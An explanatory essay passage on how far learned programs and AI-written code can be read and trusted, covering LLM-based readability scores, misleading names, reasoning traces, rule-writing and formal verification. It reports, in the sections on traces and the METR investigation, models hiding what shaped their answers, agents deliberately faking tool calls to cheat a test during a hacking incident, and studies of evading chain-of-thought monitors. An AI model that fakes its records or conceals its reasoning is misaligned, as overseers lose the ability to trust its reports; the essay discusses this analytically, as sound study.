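Researchers often call programmatic policies interpretable and support the claim by printing one or two examples. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a measurement that costs less than recruiting programmers. One copy of GPT-4 receives a program and explains it in plain language, without going line by line. A second copy receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to reconstruct the program. A third copy rejects explanations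 that contain programming jargon. The score measures how closely the reconstructed program's behavior matches the original's, using the best of five attempts.

GPT-4 got a perfect score on ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials, but scored zero on ten programs that did the same tasks and had won a contest for unreadable code. Bashir and colleagues then took 20 policies that a search had found for the strategy game MicroRTS and made them harder to read by adding lines that do nothing. The table shows how often the rewritten policy chose the same action as the original, and how often it got the same result against the same opponent.

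| Policy | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from the original | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Rewritten after adding 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| Rewritten after adding 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Another policy from the same search, picked at random | 73.3% | 61.5% |

With 23 useless lines in the program, the explanation predicted the policy's actions no better than another policy picked at random. Ten policies that people had written in Java scored higher, with 98% of actions matching, and 85% still matching after the researchers added 71 useless lines. This may be because people write clearer programs than a search does, but GPT-4's training data also contained far more Java than code in the small language used for the other 20 policies.

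The score measures how readable a program is for a particular language model. Bashir and colleagues warn that the model may have much more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. A stronger model would also give the same program a higher score without making it easier for people to read. GPT-6 Astra has written an exact Python equivalent of a Breakout network from its weights, so such a test might now rate some networks as readable. Bashir and colleagues still consider studies with people the gold standard.

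Another substitute for human readers is a model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) tested one, called Centaur, on data from experiments in which people read code. The test covered people's responses but not their response times, where the rule-set studies found clear effects.

### Reading code that an AI wrote

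In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI tools' suggestions. The acceptance rate is out of date because today's models write better code, but the study does show experts reading AI-written code closely and often rejecting it.

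People who don't know the subject may learn less from the code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Both groups had worked with readable Python, but those who had written more of it themselves understood it better.

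Neither study used learned programs, which may be harder to review. A reviewer of ordinary software can compare the code with a description of what it should do. A learned rule often has no such description, because the search was run to find the rule.

### What the names add

Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, constant and calculation has an explanation that makes sense to a person. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured this by asking people how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. Learned programs can do well by this standard. In the census program, for example, a reader can see which people a rule covers and how much it adds to their score.

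But much of the meaning that readers find in code comes from its names. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), McDermott warned other AI researchers that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understands something. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

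The same test works on a learned program. Suppose a search returns this function for an emergency department:

```
def triage(patient):
    severity = 2 * patient["over_65"] + patient["past_visits"]
    return "urgent" if severity >= 3 else "routine"
```

It appears to measure how ill the patient is. Here is the same function with new names for everything except the inputs:

```
def f(patient):
    v1 = 2 * patient["over_65"] + patient["past_visits"]
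    return "A" if v1 >= 3 else "B"
```

The second version makes it clear that the program adds up age and earlier visits and uses nothing about the patient's present condition. A 30-year-old with a sprained finger and three past visits gets A, while a 70-year-old with a first heart attack and no past visits scores 2 and gets B. Both versions do the same calculation, so only the name suggested that it measures severity.

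The input names have to be checked separately, by looking at how the data were collected. The code can't show whether `past_visits` counts visits to this hospital or to any hospital, or whether clerks filled in the column correctly.

A language model writes the names together with the code, and ordinary tests don't check them, because a program gets the same score whatever its variables are called. In Bai and Xiong's block-pushing program, the name "friction" was misleading because its fitted value was negative. Human programmers also choose misleading names. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) gave nine professional developers six pieces of production code, either with the original names or with single letters. For three of the six, the original names made no significant difference to comprehension, which the researchers attributed to poor and even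 misleading names. Good names do help, so a reader can rename the variables temporarily as a check and then go back to the original.

### Why did the search return this program?

Lipton's third kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same term for a less demanding property, that people can scrutinize the whole calculation from input to output. Any learned program with published code has that property.

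Some rule learners come close to meeting this goal. The three-rule model for predicting new arrests came from CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best list of rules it can build from a fixed set of conditions, with a penalty for length. The choice of rules therefore has a precise explanation, because no other permitted list scores better. With LLM-PV, only the last step can be explained this precisely. LLM-PV chose the program that made the fewest errors on the validation set among at most five candidates. It is as hard to explain why the language model proposed those candidates as it is to explain anything else a large network does.

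Singhal and colleagues say that LLM-PV makes the learning process transparent, because each run also returns a reasoning trace that lists the candidates and their errors. In their published example, the model tries rules about odd digits and digit sums, then remainders after division, and finally the Miller–Rabin test. The trace records which programs the model tried and how they scored, which anyone can check by running them again. It also gives the model's reasons for moving from one idea to the next, which are much harder to check. The example comes from the ChatGPT website, which shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

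Experiments cast doubt on such reasons. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

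Traces are more reliable when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had trouble hiding their reasoning on such tasks unless they got substantial help. This suggests that some parts of an LLM-PV trace deserve more trust than others. Finding ten hidden positions means solving a system of equations, and the code for that has to appear somewhere. But guessing that a list of numbers might be about primes takes only one step, so a model could make that guess because it remembers similar puzzles, then describe it as a discovery from the data.

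Even the record of what a model ran can be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the hacking incident at Hugging Face and estimated that over 7% contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked. All the successful fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, and those agents were trying to cheat a test rather than learn a rule. In LLM-PV, separate software runs every candidate program and computes the validation errors, so a user can rely on a program's score without trusting the trace.

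### Is the rule true of the world?

You can know exactly what a program computes without knowing why its rule works. Lipton points out that a model may link vaccination to more flu or less flu, depending on which other variables it includes. Invented figures for 2,000 people illustrate this.

| Group | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 80 of 800 caught flu (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
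| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

A program without access to age would learn that vaccinated people are more likely to catch flu. A program with access to age would learn that they have half the risk of unvaccinated people in the same age group. Both programs are readable and correctly describe the people in the table. The first would also pass a held-out test, because new people from the same population show the same pattern, but a doctor who read it as advice would stop vaccinating. The second program could also be missing a variable, and reading its code won't reveal whether it is. That takes knowledge of the subject or an experiment, such as a trial that assigns vaccination at random.

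A rule can also stop being true once people know about it. Lipton's example is credit scoring, where lenders use a simple model partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers can raise their score by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same as before, which lowers their ratio of debt to available credit but doesn't make them more likely to repay. People can game a neural network too, but with published code they can see exactly which number to change.

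Kumar and colleagues, whose test data include health, credit and criminal records, write that neither benchmark accuracy nor executable rules show that a model is suitable for making decisions about individuals.

### Rules from a writer that nobody quite trusts

When people don't trust a language model's judgments, they can ask it to write rules instead and check those. METR's investigators had 1.2 million entries from a message board that AI agents had used during the Hugging Face incident. With the help of other AI agents, they developed text patterns that sorted about 93% of the entries into types such as questions, results and pieces of files. One of the patterns is:

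```
^zzHOLD(?:_|[0-9]|$)
```

It matches any entry that begins with "zzHOLD" followed by an underscore, a digit or nothing. These entries count as coordination, however persuasive the rest of the message is.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the choice of patterns to the bias of language-model judges. METR doesn't give that reason when it describes the method, but its report does describe the bias. The agents that helped with the analysis, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

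Using patterns still required trust, because AI agents wrote most of them and the investigators had no time to inspect each one in detail. They checked samples of the matches instead. They had better evidence for files, because software could try to decode the pieces, and it recovered 4,489 complete files. But for one rare kind of message, they expected most of the 351 matches to be wrong.

The patterns also classify messages only by their form. A message that begins with "zzREVIEW" counts as a request, even if it reports the outcome of a review. METR had to use a language model to find out which project each message belonged to. The model was so unreliable at telling two of the categories apart that the investigators merged them.

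### Proofs instead of trust

A proof about a program can remove the need to trust its writer. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful AI systems should deliver safety-critical software together with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. A small, simple program can check such a proof, even though finding it may take great intelligence. They also suggest using AI to extract knowledge from neural networks and rewrite it as code that a verifier can check. MIPS, which Tegmark helped to develop, was an early attempt at such extraction.

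*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out three requirements for a guarantee about the physical world: a world model of the AI system's surroundings, a safety specification that defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

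An invented insulin pump shows how much work each part does. A neural network requests a dose, and this function limits it so that the patient never gets more than 5 units in any hour:

```
def dose(requested, last_hour):
    return max(0, min(requested, 5 - last_hour))
```

Here `last_hour` is the amount the pump delivered in the past 60 minutes. The patient gets the dose the network requests unless it exceeds the remaining allowance. In that case the patient gets only what remains, which brings the total to exactly 5. The limit therefore holds whatever the network does and whoever wrote the function, as long as the pump measures and delivers doses correctly.

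That proof needs almost no world model, but it guarantees little. Four units can be dangerous for someone who hasn't eaten, and a pump that never delivers insulin would meet the specification. A better specification would require the patient's blood sugar to stay within a safe range. To prove that, the verifier needs a model of how this patient's body responds to food, exercise and insulin.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model behind it. The most serious AI risks involve biology, human behavior and whole societies, and nobody has precise enough models of these or can measure their starting conditions completely. Specifications are also difficult to write, because nobody knows how to define "harm" in a way that covers every case.

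Supporters reply that the world model can be inexact if it allows a range of possibilities and the proof holds for all of them. For the pump, it might allow any sensitivity to insulin between half and twice the average. The guarantee would then cover every patient in that range, but most of them would get more cautious doses. Developers could also begin with narrow tasks where people agree on the specification, and have the system switch to a simple fallback if its measurements leave the range the model allows.

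These replies are convincing for a pump or a robot arm. They are weaker for open-ended tasks, where a range wide enough to include everything that might happen could rule out almost every useful action. A proof from the model also can't establish that the range is wide enough, because that is a claim about the world. The programs for Aguilar Martín's chess-like game passed their acceptance tests even though they lacked the rule that decided many competently played games.

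If AI systems also write the world model and the specification, people have to read and judge those instead of the controller. The specification can be short, as with the pump's hourly limit, which takes one line. But PoE-World's world model of a single Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, ran to thousands of lines and was still often wrong.
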